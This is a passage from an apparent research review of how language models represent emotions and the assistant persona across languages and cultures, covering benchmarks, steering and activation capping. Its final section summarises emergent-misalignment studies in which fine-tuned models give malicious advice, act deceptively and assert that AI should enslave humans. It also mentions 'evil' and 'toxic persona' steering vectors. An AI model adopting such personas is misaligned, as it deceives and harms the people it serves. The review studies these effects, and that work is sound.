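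Studies that use the same labels across languages can still show that English categories are usable in another language. If a probe can find anger in Hindi stories, the model represents something that corresponds to the label. But the probe would find it whether or not Hindi speakers would choose "anger" as a category themselves. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) similarly criticizes most tests of models' emotional understanding for implicitly assuming that emotional meaning is the same in every culture.

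The four lists are also too short for the guilt and shame test proposed earlier, because none includes either emotion. Wu and colleagues' list includes anxiety, fear and horror, which are all unpleasant and intense, so their data could support a similar test in Chinese.

### An experiment with native categories

The experiment suggested in the first section starts from another language's own emotion words. For example, researchers could ask Chinese speakers to list feelings without showing them English words or translations. One likely answer is 心疼 (*xīnténg*), Wu and colleagues' label for "empathic pain". It describes the ache of seeing a loved one suffer, but people also use it about wasted money. An English list would not include a category with those boundaries.

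Native speakers would then write stories about each feeling without naming it. Van der Ben and colleagues found a valence component in small models using only nine stories per emotion and 40 neutral ones. At that rate, 50 emotion words would require 450 stories, few enough for people to write. Researchers would compute the vectors as before, but using only Chinese text.

The next step is to see how much of each Chinese vector a combination of English vectors can reproduce. If v is the Chinese vector and e₁, e₂ and so on are the English ones, we look for the weights w that leave the smallest remainder r:

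v = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + r

For example, suppose the English vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the vector for 心疼 is (2, 1, 2). The closest combination of the English vectors is (2, 1, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 2). The squared length is 4 for the remainder and 9 for the whole vector, so the English vectors leave 44% of the squared length unexplained.

Part of any remainder will be noise. To find out how much, researchers could compute the Chinese vector twice, from stories by different authors, and compare the two remainders. If they are only noise, their cosine should be near 0. If it is well above 0, the English vectors are missing something common to both sets of stories. Researchers could then steer the model with the remainder alone and ask Chinese readers whether the text has moved closer to 心疼. They should also run the comparison in reverse, because Chinese vectors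 might miss parts of the English ones.

The vectors would also need testing on ordinary Chinese text. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) ran this test on English text, and the strongest activations often fell on contractions such as "don't" or on citations. Among the documents that activated the vectors most, 148 contained the name of the emotion, but the activation peaked on that word in only nine. A vector that separates stories by emotion can therefore still be poor at locating emotion in other writing.

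No one seems to have published this experiment yet. Wu and colleagues used native word associations with translated labels, and Reichman and colleagues used native text with common labels. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* also comes close. It fits a direction to a psychological rating such as valence, then examines which words lie along it in each language. This can reveal unexpected differences, but the researchers still choose the rating in advance. Chinese would be a practical language to start with because the word associations and autoencoders that Wu and colleagues used are already public.

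## Tests of whether models know how emotions differ between cultures

A model could represent guilt in the same way in English and German without knowing that Americans and Germans feel guilty about different things. The emotion features that Wu and colleagues found in both English and Chinese predicted how pleasant people find single words, not what people feel when something happens to them. Researchers test whether models know about cultural differences by describing an event, asking a model what someone in a given country would feel, and comparing its answer with answers from people there. Models have scored poorly on these tests since 2023, but the tests themselves account for some of the errors.

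### Early tests of pride and shame

In *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) compared 271 English emotion words with their machine translations into Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. They measured each emotion's distance from the others inside a model, then correlated these distances between languages. When each language had a separately trained model, the correlation with English was 0.22 for Spanish, 0.21 for Chinese and 0.06 for Japanese. In one multilingual model, the correlations were 0.63, 0.44 and 0.49.

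The researchers concluded that multilingual training pulls other languages' emotion words towards English. But separately trained models differ in more than language, so the low figures are a poor baseline. With another measure of distance, all three became negative.

According to earlier psychological studies, Americans express pride more openly, while Japanese people accept shame more readily. The researchers looked for this difference on a map of valence and arousal. As expected, the multilingual model placed English pride slightly higher in valence than Japanese pride, and English shame slightly lower than Japanese shame. It did not show the expected difference in arousal.

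They also gave GPT-3 sentences such as "I received an award in front of my coworkers" and measured how likely it was to continue with "I feel proud" or "I feel embarrassed". Embarrassment should have been relatively more likely in Japanese than in English, but its log-probability was 13.6 below that of pride in Japanese and 6.1 below it in English. The number of tokens in each phrase also affects these figures.

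GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered 19 everyday questions, and two volunteers per language rated how well the answers suited a native speaker. For China and Japan, an English prompt with "You live in China" or "You live in Japan" worked better than a prompt in Chinese or Japanese. GPT-4 said it would be nervous when asked in English about confronting a friend at the friend's home, but called this fun and exciting when asked in Japanese. The Japanese prompt used 対決, which can mean a contest, so GPT-4 may have interpreted the question as being about a game.

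### Four hundred situations in six countries

In *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test covering the United States, the United Arab Emirates, Germany, Ethiopia, India and Mexico. They collected 400 questions from native speakers, the web and language models, on topics such as family, food and dress. They wrote the questions in English, translated them with Google Translate and had native speakers check the translations.

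At least five people in each country then chose joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral for every question. The majority choice became the reference answer. If there was no majority, two more people voted. The labeling took place after translation, so each country's reference answers come from people in that country. However, the guidelines put shame under guilt, so the test cannot distinguish the two.

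One question asks how you would feel if you did not tip the waiter at a restaurant, and another how you would feel if your parents arranged a marriage for you without your input. GPT-4 saw each question with the country named in the prompt:

| Question and source of answer | US | UAE | Germany | Ethiopia | India | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tipping, people | Guilt | Neutral | Neutral | Guilt | Guilt | Guilt |
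| Tipping, GPT-4 | Guilt | Guilt | Guilt | Guilt | Guilt | Guilt |
| Marriage, people | Anger | Anger | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Marriage, GPT-4 | Anger | Anger | Anger | Anger | Anger | Anger |

Belay and colleagues print seven examples of GPT-4's answers for different countries. In six of them, GPT-4 gave the same answer for every country, and 22 of those 36 answers were correct. On tipping, for example, it got four out of six right. These examples may not be typical, but they show that a model can score about 60% without knowing how cultures differ. A better measure would use only pairs of countries with different reference answers and check whether the model's answers differ in the same way.

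The next table gives the accuracy of three models when the prompt names the country. The first figure is for English prompts and the second for prompts in the country's language.

| Country and language | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, English | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| UAE, Arabic | 0.55 / 0.48 | 0.48 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.06 |
| Germany, German | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.46 / 0.42 | 0.58 / 0.72 |
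| Ethiopia, Amharic | 0.54 / 0.29 | 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.49 / 0.23 |
| India, Hindi | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.36 | 0.39 / 0.19 |
| Mexico, Spanish | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.58 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.32 |

Belay and colleagues recommend prompting in English and naming the country, especially for languages with less training data. For GPT-4, most of the benefit came from using English. Switching from Amharic to English raised its accuracy by 25 points, whereas naming the country in an English prompt added 0 to 6 points. (The researchers also report that naming the country raised GPT-4's accuracy in Hindi by 21 points, but their tables show a fall from 0.41 to 0.40.) These models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

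### How far to trust the reference answers

In Germany, 87% of the reference answers are "neutral", so a program that always answered "neutral" would beat every model tested there. Ministral may have scored 0.72 only because it often chose "neutral". The German answer is "neutral" for both the arranged marriage and getting into medical school. It seems more likely that the German participants used the label differently, or answered carelessly, than that Germans would feel nothing in either case.

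Panels of five can also create differences by chance. Suppose that in each of two countries, 60% of people would feel guilty about something and 40% would feel neutral. A panel of five then has a guilty majority with probability 0.683, and the two countries get different labels with probability

2 × 0.683 × 0.317 ≈ 0.43

even though their populations are identical. In the actual data, pairs of countries agreed on between 29% and 55% of questions. To find out how much of the disagreement is cultural, Belay and colleagues would need a second panel in each country.

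Even a large panel would give only one answer for the whole of India, where people differ by region, religion and generation. Tests based on the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, have the same problem when they reduce a country to its average. The questions may also add stereotypes, because the researchers looked for events they expected people in the six countries to react to differently. This could make models look more knowledgeable than they are, since a model's answer is marked correct if it reflects the same stereotype as the reference answer. Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025), in *From Anger to Joy*, found that models playing people of different nationalities assigned shame, fear and joy unevenly across regions, and often did not match human answers.

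### Separating the writer from the reader

Cultural background can affect both how someone describes an emotional event and how someone else understands the description. Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, call these people the generator and the interpreter and vary their countries separately.

Turdubaeva and Lee used events from a survey in the 1990s, in which students described times when they had felt joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame or guilt. They took 350 events from each of 15 countries, all in English, and told six models to answer for each event as a person from each of the 15 countries. This gave 472,500 answers (5,250 events × 15 countries × 6 models).

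GPT-4o's accuracy depended much more on the writer's country than on the reader's. Average accuracy ranged from 0.62 for Chinese writers to 0.80 for writers from Austria and Malawi, but only from 0.72 to 0.75 across readers. The 15 scores where the two countries matched averaged 0.74, the same as the average over all combinations. Matching helped most for Chinese writers, where accuracy was 0.67 with a Chinese reader, compared with the average of 0.62.

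Turdubaeva and Lee asked models what a reader from a given country would feel "while experiencing this event", but scored the answers against the emotion that the writer had reported. Suppose a Swedish student felt ashamed of something that would make most Indians angry. A model that correctly answered "anger" for an Indian reader would be marked wrong. The study had no answers from readers in each country, so it cannot show whether models know how readers differ. It does show that changing the reader's nationality had little effect on accuracy.

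It is also unclear whether culture made the Chinese events harder. They may have been shorter or vaguer, or lost more in translation. The most common confusions were between guilt and shame, and between anger and disgust. Some of these may not be real errors, since someone who has lied to a friend can feel both guilty and ashamed.

### Results for newer models

*Tears or Cheers?* tested 17 models on situations in seven languages, with 14 possible emotions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average on text questions, at 47.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.8% in English but 29.6% in Japanese. Native speakers supplied the final answers, but the researchers kept only situations for which three language models had predicted different emotions in different languages. The test therefore leaves out any cultural difference that those three models failed to predict.

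Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ArtECulture*, used 6,792 artworks instead of events. For each one, native speakers of English, Chinese and Arabic chose the emotion it evoked, and all three groups chose the same one for only 13.6% of the works. The table gives the models' accuracy, first unaided and then with notes on what things in the picture tend to evoke in that culture:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic |
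|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6 → 60.7 | 41.8 → 61.5 | 32.0 → 37.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.2 → 60.6 | 51.3 → 61.2 | 33.0 → 38.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.2 → 60.5 | 50.8 → 65.2 | 39.6 → 43.9 |

The notes helped most with Chinese, but not all of the gain came from cultural knowledge. For another model, Qwen3.6-27B, notes matched to the picture raised Chinese accuracy from 38.7% to 63.9%, while randomly chosen notes raised it to 55.1%. The random notes probably helped by showing which emotions the Chinese participants chose most often. Matching the notes to the picture added about 9 points more. A score of 100% is unrealistic because the most popular emotion received only 70 to 76% of the votes within each language.

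Models can also be wrong about Americans. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with a study of 598 European Americans and Latin Americans. The European Americans expressed emotions that assert the self, such as pride, more strongly than emotions that connect people, such as friendly feelings. All six models predicted the opposite. The models' answers also varied less. Americans' answers were as varied as if they had used 4.9 points of a six-point scale equally often, compared with 2.8 for the models. A large amount of English text therefore does not guarantee that a model will accurately predict how English speakers feel. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that the training that makes assistants friendly may contribute to the error.

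### Naming the country or writing in its language

English prompts often work better in the newer studies too. On Japanese questions with images in *Tears or Cheers?*, Gemma3-27B scored 44.1% with an English prompt and 30.5% with a Japanese one. Qwen3.6-27B predicted Chinese reactions to art with 49.6% accuracy when prompted in English and 38.7% in Chinese, though English and Arabic prompts did equally well for Arabic reactions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that models matched Mexicans and Chileans better when prompted in English than in Spanish.

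One explanation is that the models know more about these cultures in English. Another is that they are simply better at English. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) separates the two by asking about 80 models both general questions and questions about local culture. With made-up scores:

| | English | Local language | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 80 | 60 | −20 |
| Local culture | 50 | 45 | −5 |

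A model could score lower in the local language than in English on both cultural and general questions, but with a gap 15 points smaller on the cultural questions. A study of 13 places found this kind of relative advantage for local languages in nearly all settings. Its questions covered cultural knowledge in general, so the result may not apply to emotion. Still, higher scores with English prompts are weak evidence that a model's cultural knowledge is mainly accessible in English.

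A prompt in Spanish also leaves unclear whether the person lives in Mexico or Spain. Naming the country solves this, but *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it makes answers more stereotyped.

### Why shared emotion features are not enough

To predict whether people in a given country would feel guilt about not tipping, a model needs a representation of guilt and accurate information about how strongly people there feel obliged to tip. Suppose it answers "guilt" whenever its activation along a guilt direction is above 0.5, and the activation equals its estimate of the strength of the obligation. If the true strengths are 0.9 in the United States and 0.3 in Germany, the model should answer "guilt" only for Americans. If it uses 0.9 for both, it will be wrong about Germans even though its guilt direction is identical in English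 and German.

The model may lack the German figure, or have it but not use it. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, found clear cases of the second problem with units of measurement. After one or two hints, such as the name of a French shop, models could nearly always identify the user's country, but often still answered in the wrong units. When the researchers told the models to work out the user's background first, the larger ones almost closed this gap.

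For emotions, models also seem to lack knowledge. When Chen and colleagues prompted Qwen3.6-27B to reason from its own cultural knowledge, its accuracy rose from 38.7% to 47.6% for Chinese but fell from 38.0% to 33.3% for Arabic. The model probably had some knowledge of Chinese reactions that it was not using, but much less knowledge of Arabic ones.

Measuring activations on the same questions would help separate these problems. Researchers could compute a guilt vector and measure how active it is when a model answers the tipping question for an American and for a German. If it is equally active for both, the model either has not learned the difference or is not applying it. If it is less active for the German but the model still answers "guilt", the error arises later, when the model produces its answer.

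## The assistant persona measured in 31 languages

Models represent simple concepts and the pleasantness of words fairly similarly across languages, but the assistant persona seems to vary more. Yoo and colleagues computed a separate Assistant Axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The other 30 axes had an average cosine similarity of 0.743 with the English axis, with individual values from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Random noise explains only a small part of the low Swahili figure. However, the method depends on good role-playing, and the model stayed in character much less often in languages with little training data.

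### What the axis measures in English

The Assistant Axis runs from a model's role-playing states to its default state. Lu and colleagues computed it for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, the model answered 240 questions under each of five prompts, giving 1,200 answers. They chose questions that different characters should answer differently, such as what the model thinks of people who take credit for others' work. A second model judged whether each answer was fully in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over the answers that were.

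This method doesn't guarantee that the resulting direction is important to the model, so Lu and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis on the roles alone. The first component ran from bards, ghosts and tricksters to reviewers, analysts and consultants. The default assistant was only 3% of the range from the end of this scale, but nearer the middle on the next nine components. At the middle layer, the Assistant Axis had a cosine above 0.71 with the first component in all three models. The biggest difference between characters in these models is therefore roughly how much they resemble the assistant.

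Steering along the axis changes which character the model plays. When the researchers told Qwen to act as a debugger, it still gave its name as Qwen. After they steered it away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. When they steered base models towards the assistant end, completions of "My job is to" described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose.

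The assistant persona thus seems to draw on the human helpers in the pretraining text. In Swahili or Hindi text, those helpers may be elders or religious teachers more often than consultants, which could make the axis differ between languages.

Models can also move along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the assistant end while helping with code, but moved away from it when users disclosed emotional troubles or pressed for an account of the model's inner life. Lu and colleagues proposed activation capping to prevent this. It sets a minimum position on the axis:

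h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum. If τ is 5 and an activation is at position 3, then min(3 − 5, 0) = −2, so the formula adds 2v, which moves the activation to 5. An activation at 6 does not change. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in tests that used role-play to provoke them, without lowering overall performance on four standard benchmarks. But Lu and colleagues set the axis and the minimum using English text.

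### One axis for each language

Yoo and colleagues sampled 30 of the roles, including a doctor, a genie, a hacker and a shaman, and 50 of the questions. They had GPT-5.6 Sol translate everything into 30 languages. Qwen answered in each language, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the role-playing from 0 to 3. Only answers that scored 3 counted as role-playing. For the default state, Qwen answered the same questions without any role.

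Using fewer roles and questions changed the axis little in English. The resulting axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the one Lu and colleagues published, about the same as the similarity between two runs of the reduced version.

The table gives the averages for languages grouped by their share of web pages. The last three rows come from a second method, discussed below.

| | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
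|---|---|---|---|
| Number of languages, without English | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Cosine with the English axis | 0.846 | 0.777 | 0.577 |
| Answers fully in character | 82% | 68% | 38% |
| Second method: cosine with English | 0.918 | 0.860 | 0.713 |
| Second method: length of the vector | 17.47 | 13.12 | 8.85 |
| Cosine between the two methods in the same language | 0.771 | 0.737 | 0.596 |

The three groups had the same order at every layer, although the gap narrowed in later layers. By contrast, refusal directions are nearly parallel across 14 languages, according to *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*.

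English does not seem to be the centre around which the other axes cluster. If we leave out English and Chinese, the average cosine between two of the remaining 29 languages is 0.785. Their average cosine with English is slightly lower:

(30 × 0.743 − 0.621) / 29 ≈ 0.747

where 0.621 is the figure for Chinese. If each language differed from English in its own independent way, two of them would have a cosine of only about 0.747² ≈ 0.56. The other languages must therefore have something in common that the English axis lacks.

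That common part could be a real feature of the assistant outside English, or it could be an artefact of translation, since the English prompts are originals and one model translated all the others, handling every language in a single request. Either way, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model has one English assistant and a set of imperfect copies in other languages.

### How much noise could explain

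We can estimate what the cosine between English and Swahili would be without noise from the cosines between repeated runs given earlier (0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili).

Suppose each run finds the true axis plus some random noise, and the noise in one run has nothing to do with the noise in another. If two runs have a cosine of r, then each has a cosine of √r with the true axis. For two languages,

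observed cosine = true cosine × √r(English) × √r(Swahili)

If the true axes were identical, we would expect to observe

√0.969 × √0.886 ≈ 0.984 × 0.941 ≈ 0.93

The observed cosine was 0.378. Correcting for noise barely changes this, giving an estimated true cosine of 0.378 / 0.93 ≈ 0.41. If noise were the only source of difference, the two languages would still have looked very similar.

A cosine of 0.41 is still far above what two unrelated directions would have. About 17% of the Swahili axis's squared length lies along the English axis (0.41 squared). For Spanish, the uncorrected figure is 83%.

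The correction removes only errors that differ between runs. Both Swahili runs used the same translator and judge, so any consistent mistake by either would raise the cosine between the runs while lowering the cosine with English. Yoo and colleagues repeated the extraction only in English and Swahili, so other languages, such as Hindi or Burmese, may be more or less noisy than these two.

### Shorter axes and lower starting points

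Yoo and colleagues compared three properties with each language's share of web pages: the cosine with the English axis, the axis's length, and the default state's position along the English axis. They repeated this in two models with less multilingual training. The table shows the correlations:

| Model | Cosine with English | Length of the axis | Default position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.774 | 0.904 | 0.831 |
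| Gemma 2 27B | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.862 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.482 | 0.529 | 0.657 |

The trend goes the same way in all three models but is clearly weaker in Llama. The length of an axis is the distance between the default state and the average role-playing state, so Qwen's activations change less when it takes on a role in a language with a short axis.

Activations also tend to be longer in languages with more web text, which accounts for some of the trend in axis length. Dividing each axis by the typical length of an activation in its language lowered the correlation in Qwen from 0.904 to 0.820.

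The minimum that Lu and colleagues set for capping is close to the average position of the English default state, so even a small shift puts a language below it. English was the only language whose default state was above the minimum. Capping would therefore alter ordinary answers in all 30 other languages, with the largest changes in those with the least training data.

As in the toy example in the first section, the position also depends on the fixed offset each language adds to its activations. Yoo and colleagues found a similar trend when they compared the default states directly, and again when they kept only the first 96 tokens of each answer, but neither comparison removes the offset.

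The distance between the default and role-playing states within one language does remove it, because both states contain the same offset. Along the English axis, this distance is the length of the language's own axis multiplied by its cosine with English. We can estimate it for each group from the second method in the table above:

- high-resource: 17.47 × 0.918 ≈ 16.0
- medium-resource: 13.12 × 0.860 ≈ 11.3
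- low-resource: 8.85 × 0.713 ≈ 6.3

These figures are approximate because they are products of averages, but the trend is too large for that to matter. Even with the offset removed, the default assistant and the other characters are closer together in low-resource languages. It is less safe to conclude that the default state has moved towards role-playing, because the role-playing states could equally have moved towards the default.

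Another comparison within languages supports the same conclusion. Yoo and colleagues measured the distance along the English axis between Qwen's harmful answers and its default state. The distance averaged 0.080 of the typical activation's length in high-resource languages and 0.057 in low-resource ones. But the comparison covered only two high-resource and three low-resource languages, and the confidence intervals overlapped slightly.

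Yoo and colleagues infer that it takes a smaller push to move the model fully into another role in low-resource languages. But Qwen was least often fully in character in those languages. Perhaps the distance matters less than whether the model understands the instruction to play a role.

### Weak role-playing and other confounds

Poor role-playing is the most serious problem for the comparison. In low-resource languages, only 38% of the answers counted as fully in character, so the axes for those languages were computed from about half as many role vectors as the axes for high-resource languages. Yoo and colleagues therefore recomputed every axis using all the answers. The correlations with web share hardly changed, at 0.774 for the cosine and 0.908 for the length.

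This solves the problem of unequal numbers, but it means that weak role-playing can shorten the axis. Suppose answers fully in character are 10 units from the default state, and all other answers are at the default state. With every answer included, the axis would be 8.2 units long in a high-resource language and 3.8 in a low-resource one, even if the assistant were identical in both. Weak role-playing of this kind doesn't change the axis's direction, so it would explain the trend in length but not the trend in cosine.

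Filtering the answers can change the direction of the axis. If the doctor's answers pass more often than the genie's in Swahili but not in English, the role averages in the two languages reflect different mixes of roles. Researchers could check this by recomputing the English axis using only the combinations of role and question that passed in Swahili. If the new English axis were closer to the Swahili one, filtering would explain part of the gap.

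The judge may also be less reliable in Swahili or Burmese than in English. It is told to give the top score to a model that fully plays the role, "either not mentioning being an AI or giving itself another name". In a language it reads poorly, it might give that score to a bland answer that simply doesn't mention AI. Yoo and colleagues did not check the judge's scores against those of native speakers, which they list as a limitation.

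They did not have people check the translations either. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026), a study of safety tests in 10 languages, overall translation quality had little correlation with the differences between languages for particular prompts, but severe mistranslations produced many of the most extreme cases. By analogy, a general loss of quality probably wouldn't produce the whole trend in Qwen, but a badly translated role or question could distort one language's axis. With only 30 roles, each one counts for more than in Lu and colleagues' original set. A second translator would help, because the cosine between the two versions of the Swahili axis would then include translation error.

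Even good translations would carry over English assumptions. The questions are about dropping out of college, a mistake on a medical bill and whether to honour combat veterans. Some roles, such as the elder and the shaman, may be more ordinary in some languages than in English.

How Qwen splits text into tokens could also matter. Words in languages with little training data break into more, shorter tokens, and Yoo and colleagues average activations over tokens. The number of tokens per character correlated −0.875 with the cosine, a stronger relationship than web share had. When they put both into one regression, both still predicted the cosine, with weights of similar size (0.485 for web share and −0.429 for tokens). Only web share predicted length. Token splitting may therefore account for a good part of the low cosines, though scarce training data probably causes the splitting.

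Similarity to English vocabulary was related to the cosine on its own, but not after controlling for web share, so it does not explain the pattern.

The choice of method affects the results more than any of these controls suggest. Yoo and colleagues also used the procedure from *Persona vectors*, which can start from only a description of a trait. They contrasted the default assistant with five roles far from it. This method gives the same ordering of the three groups but much higher cosines with English (see the earlier table).

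The table also shows that the two methods, applied to the same high-resource language, produce directions with a cosine of 0.771. Changing the method therefore changes the direction more than switching from English to another high-resource language does (0.918 with the second method). This makes it risky to treat 0.743 as the similarity between assistants in different languages, because that figure compares axes computed in one particular way.

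A language's share of the web is only a rough proxy for its share of Qwen's training data, and the 30 languages are not independent cases. Six of the nine low-resource ones are South Asian languages (Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam, Marathi, Gujarati and Urdu) that have influenced one another for centuries.

Even a perfect correlation would not show that a lack of text makes the assistant different. The persona selection model is compatible with that explanation, but testing it requires training models on different mixes of data. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Geva, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with facts instead of personas, in which small models were trained from scratch on artificial languages. The models formed either shared or separate representations, depending on how strongly facts were tied to the language they appeared in and how easy that language was to identify. Facts learned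 in one language were available in another only when the representations were shared.

If personas behave the same way, the amount of Swahili text might matter less than how much its characters differ from those in English text. A language with little text could still share the English assistant persona if its text described similar characters. A language's share of web text can't distinguish between these explanations.

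### What the axes have in common

Although the axes differ, most still seem to be about assistance. To interpret them, Yoo and colleagues used a Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens, which applies the model's output step directly to a middle layer. The Jacobian lens first estimates how a change in that layer affects the final layer, averaged over many prompts. They then looked for the word whose direction best fitted each axis.

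The best fit was "recommendations" for 15 languages, "policies" for 11, "activities" for two, "actions" for Burmese and "subsidies" for Swahili. When the researchers ranked all the words in the vocabulary instead, "assistance" was among the top ten for 21 of the 31 languages. The Chinese word for "eternal" was among the ten words at the opposite end of the ranking for 27.

The readings get worse for lower-resource languages. The highest-ranked token was a comma for Javanese, a soft hyphen for Burmese, and the letter "s" for both Tamil and Marathi. The ordinary logit lens gave nothing interpretable in any language, including English, so it is of little use for comparing them.

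"Recommendations" and "eternal" also differ in style. So did the sparse autoencoder features, which showed explanatory, encyclopaedic phrasing at the assistant end in 28 languages and lyrical language at the other end in 24. The axis might therefore partly measure whether an answer reads like a report or a poem. If Qwen plays a genie in flowery English but in plain Swahili, the two axes will differ even if the assistant's character is the same.

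These measurements don't show what the assistant is like in Swahili. Lu and colleagues compared different models' assistants in English with a method that is easier to interpret. They computed vectors for 240 traits and found which were closest to each model's default state. The closest traits included "calm" and "methodical" in Gemma, "pensive" and "educational" in Qwen, and "patient" and "diplomatic" in Llama. Repeating this in several languages would show whether, for example, Qwen's default character is less patient in Swahili or just harder to measure.

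### The Chinese exception

Chinese has one of the largest shares of web text in the study, but its axis has a cosine of 0.621 with the English one, the lowest of any high-resource language. Its average cosine with the other languages is also low, at 0.509, compared with 0.785 among those languages. Yet the Chinese axis is the longest, at 28.25 compared with 23.17 for English, and the Chinese default state is closer to the English assistant end than that of any other non-English language.

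The Chinese default is far from the role-playing states, as in other high-resource languages, but the difference between them points in another direction. The Chinese axis extends about 17.5 units along the English axis (its length times the cosine between the two), compared with 23.17 for English. Most of the rest must lie in directions outside the English axis. Some of the Chinese axis's length probably reflects the scale of the activations, since Chinese also has the longest activations of all 31 languages.

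Yoo and colleagues' tentative explanation is that the Chinese assistant is defined partly by following rules, while the English one is defined mostly by being helpful. Qwen's developers probably trained it on more Chinese than the language's share of the web suggests, and some of that training may concern rules. Qwen models refuse politically sensitive questions in Chinese, or answer them falsely, even though they have the relevant knowledge. Training on a narrow behaviour can shift a model's broader character, so training on rules in Chinese might have had this effect on the Chinese assistant.

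As support, they cite the word "adherence", which the Jacobian lens returned at the assistant end of the Chinese axis. But the two words ranked above it were sexual terms, which do not suggest rule-following, and the best fit for the Chinese axis was the fragment "mitig", as in "mitigate". With readings this noisy, it is easy to find a word that suits an explanation.

Comparing models would be more convincing. Gemma and Llama come from American companies, so if Chinese is just as unusual in them, political training in China cannot be the main reason. If Chinese is unusual only in Qwen and other Chinese models, that explanation becomes much more plausible. Researchers could also add rule-following examples in one language to an open model's training and see whether that language's axis turns in the same way.

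### Using persona vectors across languages

Across nine languages, steering Qwen away from the assistant end of a language's own axis changed the rate of harmful answers by about 2 percentage points more than steering along the English axis did. This difference is small given how different some of the axes are, but directions with low cosine similarity can have similar effects, as the trait vectors from early in training did.

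Kim and Kang (2026) studied vectors for an "evil" persona in *Cross-lingual transfer of evil vectors is directionally asymmetric*. As Yoo and colleagues summarise it, vectors from high-resource languages worked better in low-resource languages than vectors from low-resource languages did in high-resource ones.

A low cosine cannot explain this asymmetry, because cosine is symmetric. Noise could explain some of it, but only a little if the "evil" vectors are as noisy as the assistant axes. In that case, an English vector would have a cosine of √0.969 ≈ 0.98 with the true English direction and lose about 2% of its effect, while a Swahili vector would have a cosine of √0.886 ≈ 0.94 with the true Swahili direction and lose about 6%.

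The rest of the asymmetry may come from the language that receives the vector. If the post-training that suppresses the "evil" trait is mainly in English, an "evil" vector might have less effect in English than in Swahili. If vectors for a trait that developers do not try to suppress, such as humour, transferred equally well in both directions, the asymmetry would probably come from safety training.

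The asymmetry does not always hold. In one model, Liu and colleagues' directions for figurative language transferred better from Bengali to other languages than in the other direction.

*Personality Vector* (2025) reports successful transfer with another method. Models were trained on English dialogue to change their personalities, and merging the resulting changes into a Korean model and a Chinese one gave both the intended traits. However, the Chinese model was a version of Llama 3.1, the same family the changes came from. Transfer between related models is an easier test than transfer between languages that a model learned separately.

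A successful transfer does not prove that two languages share a concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on its strength. Activations in Greek are about a third smaller in magnitude than those in Chinese, so the same vector at the same strength changes Greek activations proportionally more. Yoo and colleagues adjusted the strength for each language. Without this adjustment, researchers could mistake a difference in strength for a difference in persona.

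Researchers could also stop treating English as the default source. *From Stories to Features* (2026) computes each concept vector from matched pairs of stories in five languages and averages the results. In a Qwen model, 376 of the 1,036 vectors promoted at least one token in a script that none of the stories used, but the study found examples specific to the concept for only 144 of those 376.

Averaging across languages might also work for the assistant persona. If the axes for the 29 languages other than English and Chinese were all of equal length and had a cosine of 0.785 with one another, the average of any 28 would have a cosine of about 0.88 with the one left out, compared with 0.747 for the English axis. An averaged axis should therefore steer most languages better than the English one, unless the 29 languages mainly share their translator's style.

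## Training in one language and its effects in others

Yoo and colleagues compared the assistant across languages in a model that was already trained, so their comparison could not show how training in one language had affected the others. A more direct test is to change a model's character by training it on text in one language, then test it in several. Researchers have done this with harmful behaviour, with personality traits such as extraversion, and with a habit of answering users with questions. Each change carried over to other languages to some extent, but unevenly.

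### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then responded to questions unrelated to code by giving malicious advice, acting deceptively and asserting that AI should enslave humans. The researchers surveyed experts before publishing and found that the result was highly unexpected, according to the Alignment Forum post on *model organisms for emergent misalignment*.

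In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to compare OpenAI's models before and after harmful fine-tuning, and linked the effect to several features for misaligned personas. Steering with the most influential one, a "toxic persona" feature, could produce or suppress the bad behaviour. This fits the persona selection model, in which training on insecure code makes malicious characters more likely, perhaps in other languages too.

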